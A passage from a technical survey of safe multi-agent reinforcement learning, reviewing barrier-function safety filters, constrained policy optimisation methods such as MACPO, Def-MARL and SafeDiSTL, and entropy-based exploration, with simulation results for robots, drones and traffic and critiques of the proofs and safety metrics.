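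The paper's theorem states that the cars are safe if they satisfy the constraints, but it does not prove that they can always do so with limited braking and steering. The constraints depend on the current speeds of neighbouring cars, so each car must observe the others accurately.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the system in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with 15 to 40 cars on five types of road. The table gives the share of cars that reached their destination without crashing or leaving the road. The last column shows results for cars that chose their skills at random but kept the barrier constraints.

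| Road | HMARL-CBF | Best alternative method | HMARL-CBF with random skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging lanes | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Intersection | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Roundabout | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Toll gate | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.91 |

The success rate was almost 100% from the beginning of training, which is good evidence that the filter makes exploration safer. But a success rate of 97% means about one car in 33 fails, so the results fall short of a hard guarantee. Some failures may occur because the filter uses a simplified model of a car, while the simulator has its own physics engine.

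If the barrier constraints guaranteed safety, the cars should not crash even when they choose skills at random. Some of the failures with random skills may be cars that got stuck until they ran out of time, but the success rate does not separate these from crashes.

### The constraint manifold

*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao et al., 2026) replaces the quadratic program with a formula. Each constraint gets a slack variable μ equal to its margin, so that h(s) − μ = 0. The combinations of states and slacks that satisfy all these equations form a surface, the constraint manifold. A robot that stays on it is safe because μ cannot be negative. Like the margin under a barrier rule, μ changes more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never reaches it.

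The formula for the robot's command adds up three parts:

- The first cancels the effect that the robot's momentum and its neighbours' movements would have on the equations.
- The second brings the robot back to the surface after small numerical errors.
- The third carries out as much of the desired movement as possible along the surface.

Evaluating the formula is much faster than solving a quadratic program at every step. Guo and colleagues estimate that 200,000 training iterations take 9.4 hours with their method and 136.8 hours with a filter based on quadratic programs.

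A learned policy gives each agent a nearby target every eight steps, and a fixed formula controls how the agent moves there. The safety certificate comes from the agents' dynamics and has no learned parts, so the guarantee applies during training as well as afterwards. The guarantee holds only if the agents start in safe states, know their own dynamics, and observe the positions and velocities of their neighbours. A suitable command must also exist within the limits of the motors.

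The proof also requires that the active constraints, those whose margin is zero, restrict motion in linearly independent directions. On a flat floor, this allows at most two active constraints at a time. Two active constraints also violate this requirement if the neighbours are on exactly opposite sides, as for the middle robot in a queue, because moving away from one then means moving towards the other.

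The braking margin relies on the neighbour's cooperation. Between two agents, the method adds to the required distance a margin that includes

v²/(2 × 2b),

where v is their closing speed and b the braking capacity of one agent. For the two robots that drive towards each other in the aisle at 2 metres per second each, this term is the 4 metres they need if both brake. If only one does, they collide after about 1.2 seconds at a closing speed of 2.8 metres per second.

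The proof seems to have a gap here as well. The margin depends on the closing speed, so its rate of change depends on how hard the neighbour is braking. Each agent would need to know the neighbour's braking to apply the formula exactly, but the proof assumes only that agents observe positions and velocities.

Guo and colleagues tested the method in six simulated tasks with three agents. The table shows four of them. The simple controller drives each agent straight towards its goal. Each cell gives the percentage of agents that stayed safe, followed by the percentage that stayed safe and reached their goals.

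| Task | Simple controller | With the manifold | With the manifold and learned targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a set of goals | 32 / 32 | 98 / 49 | 99.8 / 87 |
| Reach assigned goals | 62 / 60 | 99 / 71 | 99.7 / 72 |
| Reach assigned goals, steering like a bicycle | 61 / 59 | 97 / 55 | 98.6 / 65 |
| Fly drones to goals | 74 / 40 | 99.6 / 43 | 99.8 / 94 |

The manifold controller prevents most collisions, but agents without learned targets often get stuck. In the bicycle task, adding the controller even reduced the share of agents that reached their goals. Learned targets help agents avoid these deadlocks.

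Even with the full method, up to about 1.4% of agents broke a constraint. Guo and colleagues attribute these violations to conditions the proof does not cover: the simulation moves in discrete steps, agents estimate their neighbours' states, and sometimes too many constraints are active at once. Each agent also considers only its three nearest neighbours and obstacles. Safety nonetheless stayed close to 100% in tests with up to 21 agents or obstacles.

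### Barrier functions learned by graph networks

Designing a barrier function by hand is difficult for complicated robots, so some researchers train a neural network to find one. A graph neural network suits teams because it treats each agent as a node connected to its neighbours, so it can handle any number of agents. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) prove in *GCBF+* that a single graph barrier function can certify the safety of a team of any size. They train a candidate function together with a control policy that can use laser range measurements directly, and they have also tested the method on a swarm of drones.

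The proof requires a valid barrier function, and the network may not be one. Training reduces the number of sampled states in which the barrier condition fails, but it does not check the states in between. If a network passes the test in 10,000 randomly chosen states, it could still fail in up to about 0.03% of all states, at 95% confidence. These may be the states that matter most, those near the boundary of the safe set, where the filter intervenes and random samples may rarely fall.

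In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) show how far a learned certificate can fall short of its theory. They train a policy for the task without explicit safety constraints, then freeze it. A graph network learns to correct the policy's actions by imitating a quadratic program, with a penalty for violating the step-by-step barrier rule. After training, the network applies the correction without solving the program. The guarantee cannot cover exploration, because they train the task policy before the correction exists.

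According to the abstract, the method "consistently achieves zero-violation safety constraints", but its violation rate in the results table is 3.3%, compared with 31.2% for the uncorrected policy and 2.3% for a constrained learning method without a barrier function. It is unclear what this rate measures, because the text defines it as one minus the arrival rate, which does not match the table. Deng and colleagues warn that a poor task policy can trigger frequent corrections and cause deadlocks in narrow passages.

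Barrier functions can also guide learning instead of correcting actions. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) converts the barrier values of joint actions into a reward. At a simulated intersection, this reward led to better task performance than two hand-designed rewards and was less sensitive to its settings. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) aims to train agents that no longer need a filter. Such methods may reduce how often a filter has to intervene, but a policy that has learned to avoid corrections does not have the filter's guarantee.

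### Def-MARL and the epigraph form

*Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So et al., 2025) introduces Def-MARL, an algorithm that learns policies for a hard constraint without a filter. It avoids a source of instability in the Lagrangian method. When the limit on violations is zero, the measured violation can never be below the limit, so the penalty weight λ can rise but never fall. A large λ makes the updates large and training unstable.

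Def-MARL sets a cost budget z instead. Let J be the total cost of a policy on its task, such as the distance to the goals added up over time. Let v be its worst violation, which is positive if the policy ever breaks the constraint and negative if it always keeps a margin. For each z, the algorithm looks for the policy with the smallest value of

max( v, J − z ).

It then picks the smallest z for which this value is at most zero. The chosen policy is therefore safe and has the lowest possible cost. The table shows an example with three policies.

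| Policy | J | v | Value at z = 4 | Value at z = 5 | Value at z = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Careful | 5 | −0.1 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Standing still | 9 | −0.4 | 5 | 4 | −0.4 |

At z = 4, even the smallest value is positive, so no safe policy fits the budget. At z = 5, the careful policy's value reaches zero, so it is the solution. At z = 10, the budget would be so large that standing still looks best. z is only subtracted from the cost, so a large z does not inflate the updates as a large λ does.

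During training, the algorithm learns a policy for every budget, and a network for each agent estimates the worst future violation, a learned counterpart of the reachability value. During execution, each agent looks for the smallest budget that its network predicts is safe. Zhang and colleagues prove that the team can use the largest of these budgets, so it doesn't need a central controller. In their simulations, the agents did about as well when each used its own budget without communicating.

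Because the networks make errors, the agents need a buffer. In one task with three agents, 93.4% of agents stayed safe without a buffer and 100% with the largest one, while the cost rose from 0.102 to 0.127. Policies trained with eight agents also worked for much larger teams at the same density. With 512 agents, 99.5% stayed safe, so two or three agents per run did not.

Zhang and colleagues also flew the trained policies on small quadcopters called Crazyflies. They compared the policies with two versions of model predictive control, which uses a model to plan several steps ahead and replans continually. In the centralised version, one computer planned for all the drones. In the decentralised version, each drone planned for itself and assumed that the others would keep their current velocity.

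In the first task, three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals. Def-MARL succeeded in all 16 trials, with the drones going through one by one. Central planning succeeded only when the researchers assigned a goal to each drone, and then in 87.5% of trials. Decentralised planning, also with assigned goals, succeeded in 62.5%. Def-MARL also succeeded in all nine trials with seven drones in the same space.

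In the second task, two drones had to keep a moving target in view without getting too close to it. With Def-MARL, they learned to wait on different sides of the obstacles and take turns watching.

| Method | Average number of steps without a view of the target | Trials in which all drones stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Def-MARL | 85.5 | 16 of 16 |
| Central planning | 206 | 16 of 16 |
| Decentralised planning | 251 | 7 of 16 |

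Decentralised planning failed because the drones did not always move as their neighbours predicted. The safety radius was larger than the drones, so the violations were not physical crashes. Success in all 16 trials is encouraging but, at 95% confidence, still compatible with a failure rate of up to 17%.

Def-MARL does not offer safe exploration, because its early policies can violate the constraint during training. Its theoretical guarantee for the final policy assumes that training has found the optimal policy and value function. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee does not hold when training is inexact, and that their framework does not account for noise, disturbances or communication delays.

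## Simulation experiments on constrained policy search for teams

A team can also learn to respect a constraint from its costs alone, without a model, shield or filter that stops dangerous actions. The best-known methods for this are MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. In theory, every policy the team tries keeps its expected costs within set limits, but the implementations use approximations that break this guarantee. In simulations, these methods often reach low average costs, but they rarely eliminate violations and usually need some to learn from.

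### Agents that update in turn

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) considers agents that share a reward but have separate costs and cost limits. In each iteration, its algorithm calculates the reward and cost advantages of actions, which are the extra reward and extra cost an action brings compared with the policy's average in the same state. The algorithm then puts the agents in a random order. The first agent chooses the new policy with the highest expected reward among those that pass a cost test. Each following agent does the same, taking into account the new policies of the agents before it.

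As in the turn-taking algorithm of Alatur and colleagues, this order keeps the agents' improvements from conflicting. The team's total advantage equals the sum of what each agent adds to the choices made before it, so the team does no worse as long as no agent's contribution is negative.

Each agent also has a trust region, a limit on the KL divergence between its old and new policies. The advantages describe the states that the old policies visit, so they become unreliable if the policies change too much. The cost test uses an upper bound on each agent's expected cost:

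new cost ≤ old cost + estimated change + ν Σ D

The estimated change comes from the agent's own cost advantages. D is the largest KL divergence in any state between an agent's old and new policies, and the sum runs over all agents. The last term allows for everything the estimate misses, including the effects of the other agents' changes. If an agent has a limit of 10, an old cost of 8 and an estimated change of 1, the last term can be at most 1.

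Gu and colleagues prove that, with exact calculations, the team's expected reward never falls and every agent's expected cost stays within its limit at every iteration. This is safe exploration if the constraint is on expected cost. The cost guarantee can hold from the start only if the first policy satisfies the limits, although the algorithm can also start from an unsafe policy.

Under a hard constraint, the agents can satisfy the theorem only by keeping their current policy, so they cannot learn. Suppose the cost limit is zero and the current policy has no cost. The estimated change in cost cannot be negative, because costs never are. If some action could still be costly somewhere, any change of policy makes the last term positive, and the total exceeds the limit.

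### From the theorem to working programs

The factor ν equals 4γA/(1 − γ)², where A is the size of the largest cost advantage. With γ = 0.99 and A = 1, it comes to 39,600. To keep the last term below 0.1, the agents' KL divergences would have to add up to less than 0.0000026, and learning would be extremely slow. MACPO, the practical version of the algorithm, therefore makes several approximations:

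- It drops the last term from the cost test.
- It limits the average KL divergence over visited states instead of the largest in any state.
- It treats reward and cost as linear functions of the neural network's parameters near their current values.
- It estimates all these quantities from a finite number of episodes.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that a policy update can exceed the cost limit. When this happens and each agent has a single constraint, MACPO takes a recovery step that reduces cost and ignores reward.

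MAPPO-Lagrangian follows the theorem less closely than MACPO does. It builds on MAPPO, a standard method for teams without constraints. MAPPO keeps updates small by clipping, which removes the benefit of changing an action's probability beyond a set ratio. In MAPPO-Lagrangian, each agent subtracts λ times its cost advantage from its reward advantage and adjusts λ as in other Lagrangian methods. This update is easier to compute than MACPO's, but it can fail even in theory, as in the game with two agents and two actions.

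The guarantee is weak at typical settings. *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) ran MAPPO-Lagrangian with a discount factor of 0.96 and a target KL divergence of 0.016. With A = 1, an update that reaches this target adds at least 38 per agent to the cost bound. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted cost of an episode cannot exceed 25 anyway, so the bound provides no information.

### Results in 2021 and since

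Gu and colleagues tested MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on new benchmarks they built for safe learning in teams. In most of the tasks, the agents control different joints of one simulated robot, such as a four-legged "ant", and incur costs when it touches forbidden areas. Starting from unsafe policies, both methods quickly brought costs down to about zero, while three unconstrained methods kept violating the limits. MACPO's costs fell more steadily, and MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward. HAPPO, one of the unconstrained methods, earned at least as much reward as either of them on every task.

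Patel and Truong later tested the same two methods, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with less favourable results. They ran both on seven tasks for 3 million steps with a cost budget of 25. In four of the tasks, the agents control joints of one robot and incur costs while it exceeds a speed limit. MAPPO-Lagrangian's final average costs on these four were between 1.1 and 2.2. MACPO also had low costs on three of them, but it earned far less reward, and its final cost on the fourth was 25.3, just over the budget.

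In the other three tasks, agents move through a shared space, which is closer to a warehouse. In the easiest one, even the unconstrained methods incurred no costs, so it does not test safety. In the two harder ones, none of the five methods kept costs within the budget. MAPPO-Lagrangian finished with average costs of 56 and 76, and MACPO with 76 and 59.

A low cost can also mean that the robot has hardly learned to move. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) give this explanation for the near-zero costs of both methods after a million steps. On one of the ant tasks, MACPO had a reward of 268 and a cost of 0.2 at that point. After 10 million steps, its reward had risen to 798 and its cost to 10.5.

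Shmueli and Shperberg also used battles from the video game StarCraft, with a cost for each lost unit. MAPPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit of zero on one of 12 maps within 5 million steps, and MACPO met it on none. Their method, CA-MAMBA, learns a simulator from experience and trains the team mostly on simulated episodes. It needs far fewer steps in the real environment, but in two tasks its simulator underestimated the actual cost by about a third. CA-MAMBA did not meet the zero limit on any map in its 100,000 steps.

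### When the budget is zero

Wagner and colleagues examine why methods designed for a cost budget do badly when the budget is zero. They study a single agent, which rules out coordination as the cause. Because λ, the weight on cost, never falls at a zero budget, the result of a Lagrangian method depends heavily on where λ starts and how fast it grows. Shmueli and Shperberg tested different weights in a StarCraft battle with eight units per side. With no weight on cost, the team averaged a cost of 5.3 and won 63% of battles. With a weight of 1, the average cost fell to 1.8 and the team won 97%. With a weight of 5, the agents avoided combat and won no battles.

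Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the single-agent method that MACPO extends, has a different problem. It keeps taking recovery steps as long as no policy in the trust region has zero cost. Suppose a robot can wait at its depot or enter an aisle, where turning left earns a reward and driving straight on may cause a crash. The best safe policy always enters and turns left. But as long as the robot sometimes drives straight on, entering the aisle less often also reduces the cost. Wagner and colleagues prove that, in a problem of this form, CPO never raises the probability of entering. A robot that initially enters half the time can therefore never earn more than half of the best safe reward.

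The SB-TRPO algorithm requires each update to achieve only part of the possible cost reduction, normally 75%. If the current cost is 10 and the best policy in the trust region would lower it to 6, the new policy must lower it to at least 7. This leaves the algorithm some freedom to increase reward. In practice, it calculates one step that improves reward and another that reduces cost, then combines them using the smallest share of the cost step that meets the requirement. If the required reduction is 3, and the reward step would raise the cost by 1 while the cost step would lower it by 4, the cost step makes up 80% of the mixture.

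Wagner and colleagues prove that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, exact updates of this kind converge to the lowest possible cost and the highest reward achievable at that cost. The guarantee holds only in the limit, so policies along the way may still be unsafe.

The experiments compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, with the cost limit set to zero. Each method trained for 20 million steps with five random seeds. The table shows five of the methods on a task in which a simulated robot must reach goals without entering hazards. Safe reward is the average reward, counting any episode with a violation as zero.

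| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Episodes without violations | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | 1.6 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% | −1.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% | 0.09 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% | 1.3 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% | 2.2 |

SB-TRPO offered a reasonable compromise here, but it violated the constraint in about a third of episodes, and those episodes had an average cost of about 56. On easier tasks, it avoided violations in 99% of episodes when driving in circles and in almost 100% when hopping under a speed limit. None of the methods came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues attribute this partly to rare cost signals and noisy estimates.

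The experimenters also raised the limit for the other methods from 0 to 15. On the easier tasks, this made those methods much less safe and barely increased their reward. On the harder tasks, their reward rose modestly and their safety declined. A method's safety record therefore depends on the limit that the experimenters choose.

### Dividing the blame for a joint violation

When several robots push one package into an obstacle, a shared cost does not show which of them should act differently. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) argue in *SafeDiSTL* that blaming all of them equally can lead to deadlock. If one robot has to push sideways while the others keep pushing forwards, an equal penalty also discourages the others from pushing forwards.

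SafeDiSTL measures how deep the violation is at each step. If it exceeds the worst so far in the episode, the cost is the difference, and otherwise the cost is zero. For example, if the package comes 2, 5, 3 and 6 millimetres too close to an obstacle in four successive steps, the costs are 2, 3, 0 and 1, which add up to the worst violation, 6.

The algorithm then calculates how strongly each robot's action influenced the safety margin over the whole episode. It measures this influence as the size of the derivative of a smoothed version of the margin with respect to the action. SafeDiSTL scales each robot's charge in proportion to its influence. If three robots have influences of 6, 3 and 1, a charge of 3 becomes 5.4, 2.7 and 0.9, which average 3. Each robot learns from its own charge, while λ depends on the original cost.

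The calculation needs a simulator that can compute derivatives, which is difficult when objects collide. One can instead estimate the derivatives by changing each action slightly and simulating again, which takes more computation. The method also does not account for the direction of an influence, so a robot that pushes the package away from an obstacle can receive as much blame as one that pushes it closer.

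### Pushing a package past obstacles

Zheng and colleagues tested SafeDiSTL in five scenarios against MAPPO, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with six training runs per method. In three of the scenarios, three small robots push a heavy square package to a goal past one, two or three round obstacles. The package must stay at least 2 centimetres from every obstacle. After 15 million training steps, the researchers ran each policy from the same 500 starting positions. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the package reached the goal, stayed far enough from the obstacles, or did both ("safe success" in the paper).

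| Obstacles | Method | Reached goal | Kept distance | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MAPPO | 75.7 | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| 1 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9 | 33.4 | 7.0 |
| 1 | SafeDiSTL | 42.2 | 82.0 | 35.6 |
| 2 | MAPPO | 38.6 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 26.6 | 22.8 | 4.5 |
| 2 | SafeDiSTL | 23.8 | 55.4 | 16.2 |
| 3 | MAPPO | 17.9 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 17.1 | 21.2 | 2.2 |
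| 3 | SafeDiSTL | 13.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 |

MACPO never delivered the package. SafeDiSTL had the highest safe success in all three scenarios, by a wide margin with one or two obstacles. With three obstacles, its lead over MAPPO-Lagrangian was small compared with the variation between training runs (standard deviations of 2.3 and 1.0), and it kept the package at a safe distance less often than MAPPO-Lagrangian did. Even with one obstacle, the package came too close to it in 18% of episodes, so none of these policies satisfies a hard constraint.

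SafeDiSTL trains one network for all three robots, while MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian train one for each, so the comparison is not entirely like for like. A test that gives the robots equal blame and uses the same cost measure isolates the effect of dividing the blame. With one obstacle, the better of two equal-blame versions kept the package clear in 75% of episodes but had a safe success rate of only 5.6%. With three obstacles, it kept the package clear in 71%, far more than SafeDiSTL, but almost never delivered it. So dividing the blame mainly helps the robots finish the task, and in the hardest scenario the extra deliveries came with many more violations.

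In the fourth scenario, four agents move through two narrow passages and must stay close enough to communicate. SafeDiSTL's safe success rate was 43.9%, compared with 32.8% for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 4.4% for MACPO. MAPPO-Lagrangian satisfied the constraint slightly more often than SafeDiSTL (56.6% of episodes compared with 54.7%) but reached the goal less often.

The fifth scenario is a traffic network in which six outer regions control how many vehicles enter a shared centre. The number of vehicles in the centre must stay below about 8,800.

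| Method | Completed trips, relative to MAPPO | Time above the limit, relative to MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 47.6% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 42.5% | 0.9% |
| SafeDiSTL | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| SafeDiSTL with equal blame | 78.6% | 0.5% |

SafeDiSTL is clearly better than MACPO if brief overloads are acceptable; otherwise, MACPO is the better choice despite the lost trips. Dividing the blame had no obvious benefit here, since the version with equal blame completed more trips with only slightly more overload.

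### How the metric changes the ranking

These papers measure safety in different ways, and the best method often depends on the metric. In the Safety Gymnasium table, CPO has the lowest average cost and FOCOPS has the highest safe reward, but FOCOPS violates the constraint in two out of three episodes.

| Metric | What it measures | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | Mean cost per episode | Whether many episodes have small violations or a few have large ones |
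| Violation rate against a budget | Share of episodes whose cost exceeds the budget | Every violation within the budget |
| Safety probability | Share of episodes without any violation | Whether the team did anything useful |
| Safe success | Share of episodes that reach the goal without a violation | Whether the other episodes were harmless failures or accidents |
| Safe reward | Mean reward, with unsafe episodes counted as zero | Frequent violations, if the safe episodes earn a lot |
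| Feasible return | Highest reward at any checkpoint with average cost within the budget | Violations at all other checkpoints |

SB-TRPO, with an average cost of 18, would meet the common threshold of 25 on a task where it violates the constraint in a third of episodes. Patel and Truong report a violation rate of 0% for MAPPO-Lagrangian on a task where its average cost was 1.1. The robot therefore broke the speed limit about once per episode, but no episode exceeded the budget of 25. For a hard constraint, only the share of episodes without any violation directly measures whether a policy satisfies it. This share should be reported with task performance, because a team that stands still can score 100%.

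Safe success combines the two, but it can rank a less safe method above a safer one. With one obstacle, MAPPO had a slightly higher safe success than MAPPO-Lagrangian, although its agents came too close to the obstacle in 90% of episodes, compared with 67% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. When rewards are negative, a violation improves safe reward by replacing a negative number with zero, which is why CPO's safe reward in the table is higher than its average reward.

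A method can have a high feasible return and still become unsafe later in training. On one of Patel and Truong's speed-limit tasks, HAPPO had a feasible return of 1,362, about twice MACPO's 663. HAPPO reached that return at an early checkpoint but finished training with an average cost of 532, while MACPO's cost stayed below 1.

The number of test episodes also limits what a violation count can establish. Even if all 3,000 episodes (500 for each of six policies) had been free of violations, the true violation rate could still have been as high as one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. That bound would also apply only to the simulator, which simplifies the physics. In the package task, for example, the package cannot rotate, and the simulator smooths contact forces so that it can calculate derivatives.

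### Violations on the way to the final policy

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected training to move from simulators to the real world, where every violation during learning matters. *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* (2023) therefore reports two metrics from that benchmark. The cost return is the cost of the policy after each training episode, and the cost regret is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of steps. Only the cost regret measures safe exploration, but most comparisons focus on the final policy. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, report only tests run after training.

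Average cost can be much higher during training than at the end. Patel and Truong's own method, Co2PO, lets agents warn each other when they predict danger. On the four speed-limit tasks, it finished with average costs between 9 and 15, well within the budget of 25, but its average cost had peaked earlier at between 126 and 154, five to six times the budget. Between 29% and 45% of evaluation episodes exceeded the budget. These rates seem to cover the whole of training, because MACPO had a rate of only 1% on a task it finished slightly over budget. Patel and Truong deliberately accept early violations so that the agents learn faster.

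Even these figures omit the constraint costs of exploration. They come from evaluation episodes in which the agents act deterministically, whereas during training the agents sample their actions from their policies. As with entropy-regularised policies, sampling actions can be less safe than always taking the most probable one. Some of these learners, including CA-MAMBA and SafeDiSTL, also add an entropy bonus during training.

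CA-MAMBA's results for an ant robot with two agents depend strongly on when one looks:

| Training steps | Average reward | Average cost (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 836 | 0.0 |
| 500,000 | 1,086 | 6.8 |
| 700,000 | 1,614 | 53.1 |
| 800,000 | 1,794 | 82.9 |
| 900,000 | 1,838 | 32.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,836 | 17.4 |

The main comparison uses the last row, where the team meets the limit. Shmueli and Shperberg report the earlier overshoot and a higher total cost above the limit during training than MACPO's. They conclude that a system that cannot tolerate a single violation would also need a shield. Wagner and colleagues likewise recommend additional safeguards for policies trained with SB-TRPO.

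## Simulation experiments on entropy-driven exploration by constrained teams

A team can explore by making its actions more random or by rewarding its members for reaching unfamiliar states. Random actions are a poor choice for robots that must not collide, because robots that act independently cannot coordinate their randomness. In *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) therefore reward each agent for new observations. In their simulations, this reduced unsafe behaviour by up to 50% compared with teams trained without a constraint, with about the same task performance. But their constraints limit only expected costs, so the teams may still collide.

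### Random actions at the aisle

At the narrow aisle, a central controller that picks each of the three safe joint actions with probability 1/3 has an entropy of ln 3 = 1.10 and never causes a collision.

Robots that choose their actions independently cannot reproduce this policy. The entropy of a factored policy is the sum of the robots' individual entropies. To rule out collisions, one robot must always wait, so its entropy is zero and the team's entropy is at most the other robot's maximum, ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

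| Joint policy | Entropy | Meetings with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Central controller, three safe joint actions equally likely | 1.10 | 0% |
| One robot always waits, the other enters half the time | 0.69 | 0% |
| Each robot enters with probability 0.1 | 0.65 | 1% |
| Each robot enters with probability 0.5 | 1.39 | 25% |

Letting both robots enter at random, even with low probability, is thus worse than giving one robot the right of way. If each enters with probability 0.1, the team has less entropy than in the second row and still has collisions.

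Penalties also prevent fewer collisions when robots choose their actions independently. Suppose the temperature is 1, the penalty for a collision is 10 and there are no other rewards. The best central policy collides about once in 66,000 meetings. Under the best factored policy, one robot enters with probability 0.48 and the other with probability 0.008, and they collide about once in 250 meetings. The more cautious robot incurs the penalty only when the other one also enters, so its average penalty for entering is 4.8 instead of 10. Robots that run identical policies and cannot tell which of them should yield collide even more often, in 2.7% of meetings, with each entering with probability 0.16.

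A shared random number would remove the need for a central controller. The robots could also explore the aisle without any randomness, for example if A enters at odd-numbered meetings and B at even-numbered ones. The action entropy is then zero even though both robots explore the aisle, so one has to measure this kind of exploration by the states the team visits.

### Joint, marginal and mixture entropy

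For a team, state entropy can have several meanings. Zamboni, Mutti and Restelli (2025), in *Towards Principled Multi-Agent Task Agnostic Exploration*, compare three objectives for agents that explore before they have a task:

- The joint objective is the entropy of the joint state, which records where all the agents are at the same time.
- The marginal objective, which the paper calls "disjoint", gives each agent the entropy of its own states and ignores the others.
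- The mixture objective averages the agents' individual state distributions and takes the entropy of the result. It requires all agents to have the same set of possible states.

Suppose two robots explore a warehouse with four zones and spend equal time in each zone they cover.

| How the robots move | Joint | Marginal, per robot | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently through all four zones | 2.77 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
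| Through all four zones, never both in the same one | 2.48 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Through all four zones, always together | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Each through a different half | 1.39 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Independently through the same half | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Joint entropy is the same in the last three rows, although in the last row the robots never see half of the warehouse. Marginal entropy is the same whether the two robots divide the warehouse between them or both search the same half. Mixture entropy is higher when they divide it, because it measures how evenly the team as a whole covers the warehouse.

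The table also matters for safety, although Zamboni and colleagues include no constraints. A team that maximises joint entropy has both robots in the same zone a quarter of the time. If the zones are too small for two robots, a rule against sharing them lowers the highest possible joint entropy from 2.77 to 2.48. The same rule does not lower the highest possible mixture entropy, so in this example the mixture objective does not conflict with avoiding collisions.

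Zamboni and colleagues prove that for N agents the three quantities satisfy

H(joint)/N ≤ average H(marginal) ≤ H(mixture) ≤ largest H(marginal) + ln N ≤ H(joint) + ln N.

Mixture entropy can therefore exceed joint entropy by at most ln N, which is 0.69 for two robots, but joint entropy can exceed mixture entropy by much more.

These are averages over infinitely many episodes, but a real team may get only one. In a single short episode in which each robot visits two zones, robots that divide the warehouse can cover all four, while robots that stay together cover only two, even though their mixture entropy is just as high in the long run. Zamboni and colleagues therefore also define versions that compute the entropy over a small number of episodes, K, and then take its expected value.

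A second theorem bounds the difference between the long-run value and the value over K episodes. If one robot has S possible states, the bounds are proportional to

- √(Sᴺ/K) for the joint objective,
- √(S/K) for the marginal objective, and
- √(S/(NK)) for the mixture objective.

With two robots and 100 cells, the joint bound is about 14 times as large as the mixture bound. Adding agents tightens the mixture bound and makes the joint bound much looser. The theorem supports this comparison only loosely, because it assumes that the objective is Lipschitz, and entropy is not Lipschitz when some probabilities are close to zero.

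The experiments used the Trust Region Pure Exploration algorithm. Each agent scores whole episodes by their entropy and raises the probability of the actions it took in high-scoring ones, until its policy reaches a KL divergence limit. In the main test, two agents explored two rooms separated by a door that stays open only while one of them stands on a switch. In episodes of 50 steps, agents with the joint objective reached high joint entropy without exploring the rooms evenly, since two agents can produce many combinations of positions within a small area. Agents with the marginal objective also stayed in a restricted area. Agents with the mixture objective spread out over different parts of the rooms.

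The researchers then used the exploring policies as starting points for a task with a hard-to-find goal. Agents pretrained with the mixture objective learned faster and earned more reward than agents without pretraining, while pretraining with the marginal objective made learning worse. In a simpler task with a two-jointed arm, the joint and mixture objectives both worked, but the joint objective gave much less consistent results. These findings favour the mixture objective, but they come from only two environments with two agents each, and the main results are averages over four runs.

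### State entropy under a cost limit for one agent

*CEM* (Yang and Spaan, 2023) had already combined state entropy with a safety constraint for a single agent. The agent knows when it incurs a safety cost but has no task yet. It aims to maximise the entropy of the states it visits while keeping the expected total cost of an episode within a limit d. *CEM* does not discount the costs, because a limit such as a battery's capacity applies to the actual total.

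Calculating how often a policy visits every state is impractical in large problems. The algorithm instead measures the distance from each visited state to its k-th nearest neighbour among the others. Large distances mean that the agent has spread out its visits. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm adjusts the weight on safety by

ω ← max(0, ω + step size × (average cost − d)),

and then updates the policy within a trust region to increase entropy and reduce cost.

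Yang and Spaan tested the new method on five simulated tasks, with ten runs each. An algorithm that maximised state entropy without a constraint explored well but exceeded the cost limits. Cost-constrained soft actor-critic, which maximises action entropy, reached safe policies but explored poorly in three tasks. Adding a reward for unfamiliar states helped only partly. Only the new method ended up exploring widely within the limits. Wolf and colleagues classify the work as empirical, although it includes an argument that the safety weight approaches its best value under certain assumptions.

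In two of the tasks, the trained policies then guided a new agent, the student, as it learned a specific task. The guide took over when the student began to act unsafely. A guide trained with action entropy kept the student safe, but the student learned less than a student without a guide. A guide trained with constrained state entropy let the student earn high rewards quickly while staying within the cost limit.

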